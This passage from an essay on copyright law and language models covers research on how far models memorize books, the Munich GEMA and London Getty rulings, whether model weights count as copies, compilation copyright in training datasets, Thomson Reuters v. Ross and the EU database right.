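Cooper's critique appeared in September 2026, after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in lawsuits. Cooper accepted that the long runs were real extractions but called the coverage figure invalid. The figure counts matches as short as five words, far below the usual 37, and 100 versions of each passage give a model many chances to produce common phrases. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

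Cooper also argued that the summaries could supply the wording. For example, if "The Return Half" contains the words "she wrote the date in the back of the hymn book", and a summary mentions a clerk who records each date on the back pages of a hymn book, a good model might write the original sentence just by following the summary. Removing shared five-word phrases would not catch this, because the summary and the sentence don't share one. Cooper said that the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

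The claim that such outputs could replace the books is even weaker. The covered words are scattered through about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a reader would need the book itself to pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimated that producing the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, far more than the price of all 81 books.

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains some of the evidence that Cooper said was missing. Liu and colleagues report that coverage averaged 48.5% for books by authors whose work they had not used in fine-tuning. Runs of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the covered words and runs of 50 words or more for 5.6%, so the long runs covered less than 3% of a typical book. For books by authors whose work they had used, coverage averaged 35.2% and the long runs covered about 0.6%.

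To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, they also compared each book with outputs the models wrote about a different book. Coverage averaged 11.1%, well below their main results, so common phrases do not explain all the short matches. But a summary of a different book gives the model the wrong names and events, so the test can't detect the leakage that Cooper described.

In another check, how closely a summary resembled its passage had almost no correlation with the longest match a model produced. This is good evidence that summaries do not explain the long runs, but weaker evidence about the runs of five to nine words, which make up most of the coverage.

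Cooper helped develop the stricter measures that the critique defends, but the researchers' breakdown supports the main objection. The 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much of a book a model has memorized. The evidence is much stronger for certain books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in runs of 50 words or more. That is a great deal of memorized text, even by the usual 37-word standard.

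### Memorized passages under the legal test

The ordinary test for infringement works well on a memorized passage, because a long match is strong evidence that the developer copied the author's words and that the output is similar to them.

A judge would still have to disregard anything that copyright doesn't protect. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could produce parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but they were famous quotations. One was a passage from the King James Bible, which the book's author, Ta-Nehisi Coates, can't claim as his own. Copyright notices are also easy to extract, but reproducing one wouldn't be enough to win an infringement case.

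The 50-token standard is scientific, not legal. A match of that length, about 37 words, is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may be too little of a long novel to infringe, though it could be most of a short poem. A match also doesn't prove where the developer found the text. Several models had memorized the same famous passages from *Beloved*, which appear on many websites. A developer that copied them from a website has still copied Morrison's words, but may never have had a copy of the novel.

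Even a successful claim of this kind would do little to settle whether a model's outputs are derivative works. Someone who extracts *Harry Potter* gets the book with a few changes in spelling and formatting, which most lawyers would call a copy, not an adaptation. These experiments looked for identical or nearly identical words, so they don't show that models habitually recast or transform particular works, and they would all miss the cable-car story.

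Lemley and Cooper describe the experiment that came closest to finding an adaptation. Given the first few sentences of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a continuation that did not reproduce his text but did name his hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt. Names alone aren't protected, but a new story about a recognisable character could be a derivative work, as the Ninth Circuit said of the unofficial levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. Finding such stories would require comparing plots and characters, which is much harder to automate than counting matching words.

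A memorized passage also does not prove that a model's other outputs are derivative works. J. K. Rowling would have a strong claim over the passages of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces, but those passages would not help her claim rights over an unrelated output, such as a letter to a landlord.

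## Whether the weights are themselves a copy or derivative work

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening words, so the novel must be in the model's weights in some form. Judges and scholars disagree about whether that legally makes the weights a copy or derivative work of the novel. The answer matters a great deal for J. K. Rowling's rights over the weights file, but much less for her rights over the model's other outputs.

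### What a copy in the weights would mean

Under US law, making an unauthorised copy can infringe even if nobody ever looks at it. If a model's weights contain a copy of "The Return Half", as Lemley and Cooper explain, the company made that copy by training the model and makes another each time it puts the weights on a new server, even if no user ever receives a sentence of the story.

Companies that publish their weights face the most legal risk. Meta lets anyone download Llama's weights, and each download could be a new copy of every book the model has memorized, whereas Anthropic does not release Claude's. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think a strict application of the law would do so.

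The weights could count as a copy even if they contain only a few protected paragraphs. The copyright owner could also ask for more than money. The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. A judge would have good reasons to refuse such a drastic order, but the compromise of deleting only the articles may not be possible. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one work completely from a set of weights, and attempts can damage the model's other abilities.

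A developer would still have defences. Two judges in California have held that training a language model was fair use, and Lemley and Cooper think many of the same arguments apply to a copy that stays unused in the weights. The fair use defence is weaker for the weights in one respect, because developers usually sell the model and not the dataset. Lemley and Cooper also suggest that a judge might dismiss a copy as trivial if users can't practically access it, but no court has yet accepted that argument.

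### Why outputs do not inherit the claim

Suppose a court decides that a model's weights contain "The Return Half" and are therefore a derivative work based upon it. The writer might then argue that the lighthouse story is based upon the weights, and therefore upon "The Return Half" too.

The argument fails because her protected expression has to be present at every step. If a Spanish publisher issues an unauthorised translation of her story, with a long preface by the translator about island ferries, the book infringes her copyright. But a magazine that reprints only the preface copies none of her expression, even though the translator would never have written it without her story. The lighthouse story, like the preface, contains none of her expression.

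A judge would therefore have to compare each output with the story. The copied opening would infringe and the lighthouse story would not, whether or not the weights were a copy.

A claim over the weights could still indirectly affect outputs that don't infringe. US law allows a copyright owner to recover the infringer's profits attributable to the infringement, so the writer could ask for a share of subscription income earned almost entirely by helping other people with letters and homework. A court order barring use of the model would stop all its outputs. Authors might gain some of the bargaining power they were denied when judges rejected the theory that every output is a derivative work.

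### When a work is in the weights

The US copyright statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A copy doesn't need to look like the work. For example, a hard disk that stores a film as ones and zeros is a copy of the film.

Beyond that, the definition is little help. Lemley and Cooper point out that it contradicts itself, because a work counts as "fixed" only if its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means a pirated DVD is not a copy. Courts have always ignored this problem, but it makes a close reading of the statute a poor way to settle the status of model weights.

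In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that if a model can produce long passages of a book word for word, those passages are in the model. Extraction, they write, is "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause".

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann take a similar approach to derivative works, arguing that a model derives from a work to the extent that it is similar to that work. That rules out the claim that a model derives from everything in its dataset. A judge can't compare billions of numbers directly with a short story, so in practice she would have to compare the story with the text people can get out of the weights.

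The U.S. Copyright Office takes much the same view in its 2025 report, that the answer depends on whether the weights have retained substantial protected expression from a work. Because a file of weights is stable, the Office regards anything the file contains as fixed. Lemley and Cooper complain that the Office cites no case for this.

Some scholars think this gives too much weight to extraction. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv and colleagues stress that nobody can read a work directly from the weights and that extraction depends on the researcher's prompts and prior knowledge. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may hold information about the picture, but a recognisable image appears only after somebody processes the scan.

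Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate program builds the image from a brain scan, whereas the model generates the passage itself. A properly designed test also rules out the prompt as the source of the text. These are good reasons to think the information is in the weights, but they leave open whether the Copyright Act treats information stored this way as a copy.

Lemley and Cooper are more cautious than Cooper and Grimmelmann on the legal question, and expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. *Harry Potter* would qualify, because Llama 3.1 70B reproduces it every time under the same settings. They compare the weights in that case to stored instructions for making the book. The Ninth Circuit treated the unofficial levels for *Duke Nukem 3D* similarly, although those files contained none of the game's pictures.

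*Sandman Slim* would not qualify, because the researchers failed to get any significant part of it from the model. The cases in between are harder, such as a passage that the model produces once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper doubt that the weights contain a legal copy of such a passage. They argue that the other 999 continuations aren't already in the model, just as every possible letter isn't already in Microsoft Word. It would be odd to say that only the infringing continuation was. They compare the model to a set of ingredients and write that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

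This is the weakest part of Lemley and Cooper's argument, and they partly acknowledge the problem. The memorized passage might have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the others has a probability of one in a hundred million. The model would then be 100,000 times more likely to produce the author's words than any given alternative, because somebody trained it on those words. Microsoft Word is not more likely to produce one passage than another. The model's weights also stay the same between attempts. As Lemley and Cooper explain elsewhere in the article, the output varies because of how the system picks tokens. A judge could reasonably conclude that the passage is stored permanently and the software retrieves it unreliably.

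Under their test, whether a model contains a copy would also depend on how far extraction research had advanced, so a model might become an infringing copy on the day somebody published a better method. They accept this strange consequence, though they would prefer a rule based only on outputs. They doubt that current law allows such a rule.

Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of these cases, though he discloses that he had no clients as of July 2026. The narrow test would suit AI companies better than the Copyright Office's view does, but it would still leave Meta with an infringing copy of *Harry Potter* unless a defence applied, a point that a company's lawyer would be unlikely to want to concede.

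### The compression argument

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2025) argues more broadly that training compresses the dataset into the weights, so the weights could be a reproduction of the works in it or, more likely, a derivative work. If compression alone were enough, an author might have a claim over the weights even if nobody could extract a line of her book from them.

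Training really is a kind of compression. Suppose two people have the same language model and one wants to send the other a passage. The sender can leave out whatever the model predicts and transmit only the corrections. With an efficient code, a token to which the model gives probability p costs about −log₂ p bits to send, so the cost of a passage depends on its total probability:

| 50-token passage | Probability under the model | Approximate cost |
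|---|---|---|
| Memorized, with each token at 99% | 60.5% | 0.7 bits |
| Passages from books published after training | 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 53 to 90 bits |
| Any passage, as plain text without a model | – | about 1,600 bits |

The memorized passage can be sent in less than one bit because the receiver's model already supplies nearly all of it. This is strong evidence that the passage is in the weights. But the model also shortens passages from books that didn't exist when Meta trained it, from about 1,600 bits to 90 or fewer. The weights can't contain those books. The model compresses them because it predicts English well, so compressing a text well does not show that the model holds a copy of it.

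The weights are also too small to hold the whole dataset. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit per token. Lemley and Cooper likewise conclude that such a model could not store all its training data without loss.

In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG files save space by discarding detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann added that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". A slightly blurred photograph can still be a copy, because people can recognise the original. The compression argument works for memorized passages, which are the sharp parts, but it adds little there to the evidence from extraction. It is far too weak to show that the weights copy the rest of the training data. Training on Richard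 Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, for example, may have improved the model's ability to generate urban fantasy, but Kadrey doesn't own the conventions of that genre.

### The early American rulings

The first US plaintiffs to attack the models themselves argued broadly that a model is a derivative work of whatever a company trained it on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs claimed that Meta's LLaMA models could not function without information taken from their books. Sarah Silverman's complaint against OpenAI made the same claim about its models. In November 2023, Judge Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical" in *Kadrey*. He saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. A month earlier, Judge Orrick had dismissed a claim by artists that Stable Diffusion was a derivative work of their pictures.

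We can learn little from these rulings about models that have memorized a particular book. The authors suing Meta argued that the model needed their books, which doesn't show that it contained recognisable parts of them. The extraction of *Harry Potter* from a later Llama model came afterwards. Judge Orrick also became more receptive once the artists added evidence that image models can reproduce training pictures. In August 2024 he held that storing their works as mathematical representations did not defeat their claim at that stage.

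Lemley and Cooper note that no US court has decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered the status of weights and appear to have reached opposite conclusions.

### GEMA v. OpenAI in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts, only what they have learned from the dataset as a whole.

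The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the words of HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction. Much as computer scientists do, the judges concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence.

European law made this step easier than US law would have, because the judges did not have to apply an American definition of fixation. A 2001 EU directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", whether temporary or permanent. The judges held that it did not matter that the weights represent the lyrics only as probabilities, because a user can still make the chatbot produce the lyrics.

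OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining in section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which permits copying in order to analyse large amounts of material. The court held that the exception did not apply, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Copying lyrics into a dataset to analyse them may be data mining, but keeping the lyrics in the finished model isn't. That distinction is sensible, because information about how lyrics work is different from the lyrics themselves.

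The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics "both in the model and in outputs", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The judges accepted that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model, but still put the burden on OpenAI. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may need filters, licences or retrained models to comply. A filter would deal with the outputs but leave the lyrics in the weights.

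### Getty Images v. Stability AI in London

A week earlier, on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty, which licenses photographs, had complained about the training of Stable Diffusion and about its outputs, but dropped both claims during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

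That left Getty with a claim designed for goods made abroad. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, importing or distributing an "infringing copy" can be unlawful, and an article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making its weights had involved copying Getty's photographs. According to the law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not contend that the model stored any of the photographs.

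The judge accepted that a model could in principle be an "article", even though software is not a physical object, but she held that an infringing copy must be a copy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the weights neither stored an infringing copy nor were one, and that they were the product of patterns learned during training.

An example shows why the judge was reluctant to go further. Suppose a publisher in another country photocopies thousands of novels without permission, counts how often each word appears, and prints the results as a frequency dictionary. Making the dictionary this way in Britain would have involved infringement, but few people would call it a copy of the novels. On Getty's interpretation, any bookshop that knowingly imported it might be dealing in infringing copies.

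The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had outputs that reproduced lyrics word for word, and it argued that the model contained them. Getty argued about how the model was made and didn't claim that it contained any photographs, so the judge didn't have to decide what would follow if it did. A claimant who could extract a recognisable photograph from Stable Diffusion would have a much better case in London than Getty had. The judge's description of weights as purely learned patterns would count against that claimant, but it is too sweeping for a model that can reproduce a training example.

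### The appeals

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the same month the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal. When she granted permission in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and said no court had considered it for an AI model before. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

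The Munich judges declined to send their case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and pointed to a Hungarian case already before it. In that case, the online news publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court had asked whether training a language model reproduces the publisher's articles, which might have led to an EU-wide ruling.

That now looks unlikely. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He still discussed them and said that training involves acts of reproduction, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. The judges don't have to follow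 his advice. If they do, the Munich Higher Regional Court will have to decide without their guidance whether memorized lyrics are a reproduction, or refer the question to them itself.

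## What copyright covers in a training dataset as a whole

GEMA and the novelists suing Meta rely on copyright in particular songs and books. AI companies can rarely do the same. Henderson and Lemley point out that these companies have no strong claim to own the content they train on. They may still have a US copyright in their datasets as compilations. The rule that determines how much that copyright protects comes from a dispute over telephone directories.

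### The telephone directory case

Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, published an alphabetical directory of its subscribers. Feist Publications, which made larger regional directories, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist copied many of them anyway. The copying was easy to prove because Feist's book included four people whom Rural had invented to catch copiers.

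In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that it had taken nothing original from Rural's telephone directory. Names, towns and phone numbers are facts, and nobody is the author of a fact. Copyright can protect a collection of facts if the compiler used at least a little creativity in choosing or arranging them. Rural had not, because it listed every subscriber alphabetically, as any telephone company would.

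In *Feist*, the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" approach, under which some courts had protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them. Spending $50 million on cleaning a dataset therefore does not strengthen a company's copyright claim unless the money paid for creative choices.

Most collections pass the test. A list of somebody's favourite short stories, for example, is creative enough. But the Court called the copyright in a collection of facts "thin". A competitor may reuse the facts as long as its collection doesn't have the same selection and arrangement.

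### How much of a selection a copier must take

Later in 1991 the Second Circuit had to decide how similar two selections must be. In *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today*, a publisher had compiled a business directory for New York's Chinese-American community, with about 9,000 listings in about 260 categories. She left out businesses that she thought would soon close, and created categories such as one for bean curd and bean sprout shops. The court held that both the selection and the arrangement were original.

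A rival directory had about 2,000 listings in 28 categories. About 1,500 of those listings, or three quarters, also appeared in the first directory, where they made up only a sixth of the total. The court found no infringement. It asked whether both publishers had used the same principle to select their listings, and it noted that the rival had not duplicated any self-contained part of the earlier book. The categories were also quite different.

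The Ninth Circuit set a higher bar for infringement in *Experian v. Nationwide Marketing* (2018). Experian, a credit-reporting company, had a marketing database of more than 250 million records pairing names with addresses. A competitor had bought a suspiciously cheap list of about 200 million. The court held that Experian's method of choosing among conflicting addresses was creative enough for copyright. Because the protection was thin, however, Experian had to show that the competitor had copied more or less the whole compilation, and an 80% match was not enough. The court revived Experian's claim that the list was a trade secret, which helps explain why companies keep valuable datasets private.

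Under these rulings, the editor of the anthology of 500 sea sonnets arranged by weather should win in either court if a rival prints 490 of the sonnets in the same order. She should lose if he takes 80, adds 400 others of his own choosing and sorts them all by date. If he takes 400 and puts them in a new order, *Experian* counts against her. She could answer that *Experian* was about addresses, and that choosing poems by taste deserves more protection than a rule for picking the right address.

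A compiler also can't use a copyright in the arrangement to stop others from copying the contents. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a software company had designed a database in which Wisconsin tax assessors recorded details of local properties. The Seventh Circuit accepted that the design, which sorted the data into 456 fields in 34 categories, was original. WIREdata wanted only the raw data, for use by estate agents. Judge Richard Posner held that taking the data would not infringe. He added that if WIREdata had to copy the database structure to get the data, that copying would be fair use.

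The software company had also argued that extracting the data would create a derivative work. Posner found this argument mysterious, since the data came from the assessors and the company had contributed only the categories. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it claimed to own the facts in a model's answers because it had compiled the dataset.

### What a curator could own

In all these cases, somebody copied a collection directly, so the rulings apply most easily to a rival who downloads a dataset. Whether training reproduces a collection's selection of material is a separate question, which the media-data company Gracenote has raised against OpenAI.

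Many large datasets are web crawls that software has filtered. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used parts of it for training. LAION built the list from a public archive of web pages. Software removed tiny images and very short captions, then scored how well each remaining caption matched its picture. English-language pairs had to score at least 0.28 to be included.

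At most, LAION could have a claim against somebody who copied nearly all of its list. It could argue that people chose the filters and the cut-off, and that *Experian* protected a selection on a similar scale. But a rule that keeps everything above 0.28 is rather like Rural's decision to list every subscriber, and US copyright doesn't cover methods. Anyone may run the same filters over the same archive, and would get nearly the same list without copying LAION's. LAION would have no claim based on the order of the list, which carries no meaning and is shuffled by training software.

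A curator who chooses the proportions of a mixture has a better claim to copyright. The Pile, a dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and Wikipedia. It repeats some sources to give them more weight, so Wikipedia appears three times. Choosing 22 sources out of hundreds and deciding how much of each to use is the kind of judgment that *Feist* protects. Mixing only two or three sources would probably not be enough, since the Copyright Office generally refuses to register compilations that small.

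EleutherAI's copyright in the Pile would cover the finished dataset but not the proportions of its sources, which are close to a list of ingredients. A rival could gather its own medical papers and code and combine them in the same ratios without infringing that copyright. EleutherAI could also lose protection for the part of the Pile that came from Books3, a collection of pirated books.

The case for copyright in a whole dataset is strongest when people pick a small set of examples by hand for fine-tuning. In 2023, for a project called LIMA, researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples. They chose 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote most of the others themselves. They relied on taste, much as an anthology's editor does, and a rival who copied the whole set would probably infringe their copyright in it.

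The researchers would also hold copyright in the examples they wrote, because those are ordinary literary works. If someone copied twenty of them, the researchers would have a claim over each one, which they would not have for twenty of the website answers.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on copying for AI training heard a case involving Westlaw, a legal research service that Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw publishes judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. Its editors have also written a large number of headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises. The Key Number System arranges this large collection of headnotes and opinions by legal topic.

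Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. It asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired another company, LegalEase, to produce training data. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

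The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the same headnote, so the memos contained some of the editors' matching as well as their wording. The finished search engine looked through about ten million opinions and returned passages from them, none of which belonged to Thomson Reuters, and it generated no text of its own.

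Judge Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge, left the main questions to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025). Ross's own expert had found 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. Bibas compared each headnote with the question and the original opinion, and concluded that for 2,243 of them no reasonable jury could doubt that LegalEase had copied the headnote.

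The headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up an example based on *Feist*. In it, a headnote summarises the Supreme Court's definition of originality in one sentence, and a memo turns that sentence into a question, using the headnote's wording rather than the opinion's.

Bibas held that the headnotes were original both individually and as a compilation. He compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes a statue by choosing which parts of a block of marble to cut away. By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes a judge word for word would be original. That seems to go too far, because the editor adds only the choice of a sentence that anyone may quote. The Third Circuit agreed that the 2,243 headnotes were original. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court left open the status of word-for-word quotations, since none of the 2,243 was one.

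It mattered a great deal that each headnote had its own copyright. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which is consistent with the 21,787 that Thomson Reuters had accused it of copying. Since 17% of a directory was too little in *Key Publications*, a claim based on copying 0.08% of a compilation would almost certainly fail. But the Third Circuit treated each headnote as a complete work.

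The case gives much less guidance on arrangement. Bibas held that the Key Number System was original, even if a computer program did most of the sorting and the main topics matched ordinary law school courses. The Third Circuit did not review that holding, treating the issue as forfeited because Ross had not challenged the system's originality in its briefs.

No court has decided whether Ross copied the system, either. In his first opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Bibas wrote that LegalEase sent Ross a list of 91 Westlaw topics. Ross admitted that it had "considered" them when it drew up 38 topics of its own for an experiment it later abandoned. The ruling is therefore weak support for a curator whose only claim is to a dataset's structure.

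### Why Ross lost on fair use

Ross's main defence was that it used the headnotes only inside its training process and never showed them to customers. The law firm FKKS reports that Judge Bibas rejected the argument that Ross had merely turned the headnotes into numerical data. But he counted the third fair use factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour because the outputs did not reproduce the headnotes. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found it puzzling that Bibas could say this and still conclude that Ross's use was not transformative, meaning it did not serve a new purpose.

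The Third Circuit was stricter. Brinsa quotes its conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The judges also counted the third factor against Ross. They accepted necessity as a reason for copying but not convenience, and Ross took the headnotes because that was quicker than working from the ten million free opinions it had. In Posner's hypothetical, by contrast, WIREdata would have had to copy the structure to reach data that anyone could use.

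The effect on the market also counted against Ross, which advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and had won some of Westlaw's customers. Bibas had relied partly on a potential market for legal AI training data, according to passages quoted in Sookman (2025). That reasoning risks being circular, because any unlicensed training could then count as a lost licence fee. Competition with Westlaw itself is the sounder basis, and the Third Circuit relied on it.

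Training can infringe even if no output contains a word of protected text. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the infringement lay in the memos, which copied Westlaw's headnotes as a step in building Ross's search engine. Thomson Reuters did not need to show that the search results were derivative works, and they plainly weren't, because they contained the words of judges and not those of Westlaw's editors.

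### The argument over the ruling

Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to authors' work, supported Ross on appeal. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and harmed fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it, because otherwise whoever wrote it down first could end up owning the idea. *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), from a group of Ross's other supporters, makes the same objection and also argues that individual headnotes are not original enough for copyright.

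The objection is serious for short statements of law, because an editor who has to be accurate has little room to vary the wording. In Bibas's own example, there aren't many sensible ways to say that an original work must be independently created and slightly creative. The objection is weaker for these headnotes. Bibas picked the 2,243 partly because their wording differed from the opinions, so at least two people had worded each point differently.

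Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several library organisations argued that any copyright in the headnotes was "extraordinarily thin". Bibas partly agreed, requiring closer similarity where a work contains less protected expression, but he found the memo questions similar enough to meet that stricter test.

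The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, backed Thomson Reuters. Its lawyer Kevin Madigan defended the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The best support for the title's claim is that the court treated training as a step towards a product, because generative AI companies also argue that training is a new use in itself. After this ruling, a judge may instead focus on what the finished product does and whom it competes with.

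The risk to those companies depends on the product. A chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news competes fairly directly with a newspaper. It is harder to say that a general assistant has the same purpose as "The Return Half". The Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system was not generative. Its rulings also don't bind the judges in New York and California who are hearing most of the suits against AI companies.

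The ruling may not be final even for Ross, which shut down its service in 2021. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case.

### The European database right

The European Union protects the effort of compiling data, which *Feist* held that US copyright does not. Its 1996 Database Directive provides copyright in a database's original selection or arrangement, much as US law does. It also gives a separate right to anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, even if no creativity is involved. This second right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

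The owner of this right can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents. "Extraction" here means transferring the contents somewhere else, for example by downloading them, not getting memorized text out of a model. A part can be substantial because of its size or the investment behind it. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe.

Researchers at the University of Freiburg compiled a list of the 1,100 most important German poems from 1730 to 1900, based on how often anthologies had printed them. The publisher Directmedia used the list to choose poems for a CD-ROM but took the texts from other sources. Of the 876 poems on the disc from roughly the same period, 856 were on the list. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that this could count as extraction under the EU database right, even though the publisher had consulted the list on a screen and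 judged each poem for itself.

The European database right favours different datasets from American copyright. A filtered web crawl, which has the weakest copyright claim, may have a strong claim to the database right because gathering and checking billions of items is expensive. The 1,000 hand-picked LIMA examples would have the best copyright claim but might not involve enough investment for the database right. Writing new examples wouldn't help, because the Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only the cost of finding, checking or presenting data counts, not the cost of creating it.

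In 2021 the Court of Justice held that extraction infringes the EU database right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it does not protect a dataset that a company compiles in California. The EU's exception for text and data mining, which OpenAI invoked unsuccessfully in Munich, applies to databases too, unless the owner has reserved its rights. LAION is in Germany and could probably claim the database right, but it released its list under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

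## Whether training carries over a dataset's selection and arrangement

Suppose a rival downloads the anthology of 500 sea sonnets, trains a model on it, deletes the file and starts selling the model. The editor could sue over the download, because it copied her whole collection. Suing over a sonnet that the model writes for a customer would be much harder. Henderson and Lemley reach the right conclusion about this difficulty, but they explain it by how models learn, and the conclusion doesn't need that explanation.

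### The argument, premise by premise

Henderson and Lemley start from the rule that a compiler's copyright covers only creative choices about the collection. They argue that training gives some examples far more influence than others, so models do not necessarily learn from the collection as a whole.

Then they apply the substantial similarity test. They think a model will rarely meet it, and that an owner who could meet it would do better to sue over copying. They conclude that a model's outputs are unlikely to be derivative works of its dataset.

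The conclusion is about outputs, but Henderson and Lemley apply the similarity test to "the defendant's product (here, the model itself)". They also compare the model with a "particular underlying original", which suggests one book or picture, although the work at issue is the dataset. In theory, a model could preserve the editor's choice of 500 sonnets without closely resembling any one of them.

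An editor who selects 500 poems and arranges them by weather owns only that selection and arrangement. If a model trained on the collection writes a sonnet about a harbour, the sonnet contains neither, so it contains nothing the editor owns.

This version does not depend on influence. Even if training gave all 500 sonnets equal influence on the harbour sonnet, the result would still be one fourteen-line poem. Uneven influence would not defeat a good claim either. A film can be a derivative work even if it uses only three chapters of a novel. If the rival's model printed 490 of the sonnets in the editor's order, the editor should win even if ten famous sonnets had shaped the weights most.

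An output can occasionally reproduce somebody's selection. A user might ask a chatbot for the contents page of a well-known anthology and get the whole list in order, which could infringe the anthology editor's copyright. But the contents page was one training example, which the model memorized like any other passage. The training dataset is a separate collection, and it rarely includes a list of its own contents.

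### What becomes of an arrangement in training

Companies that train large models would add the anthology to a much larger dataset, and most of the editor's selection and arrangement would be lost before training began.

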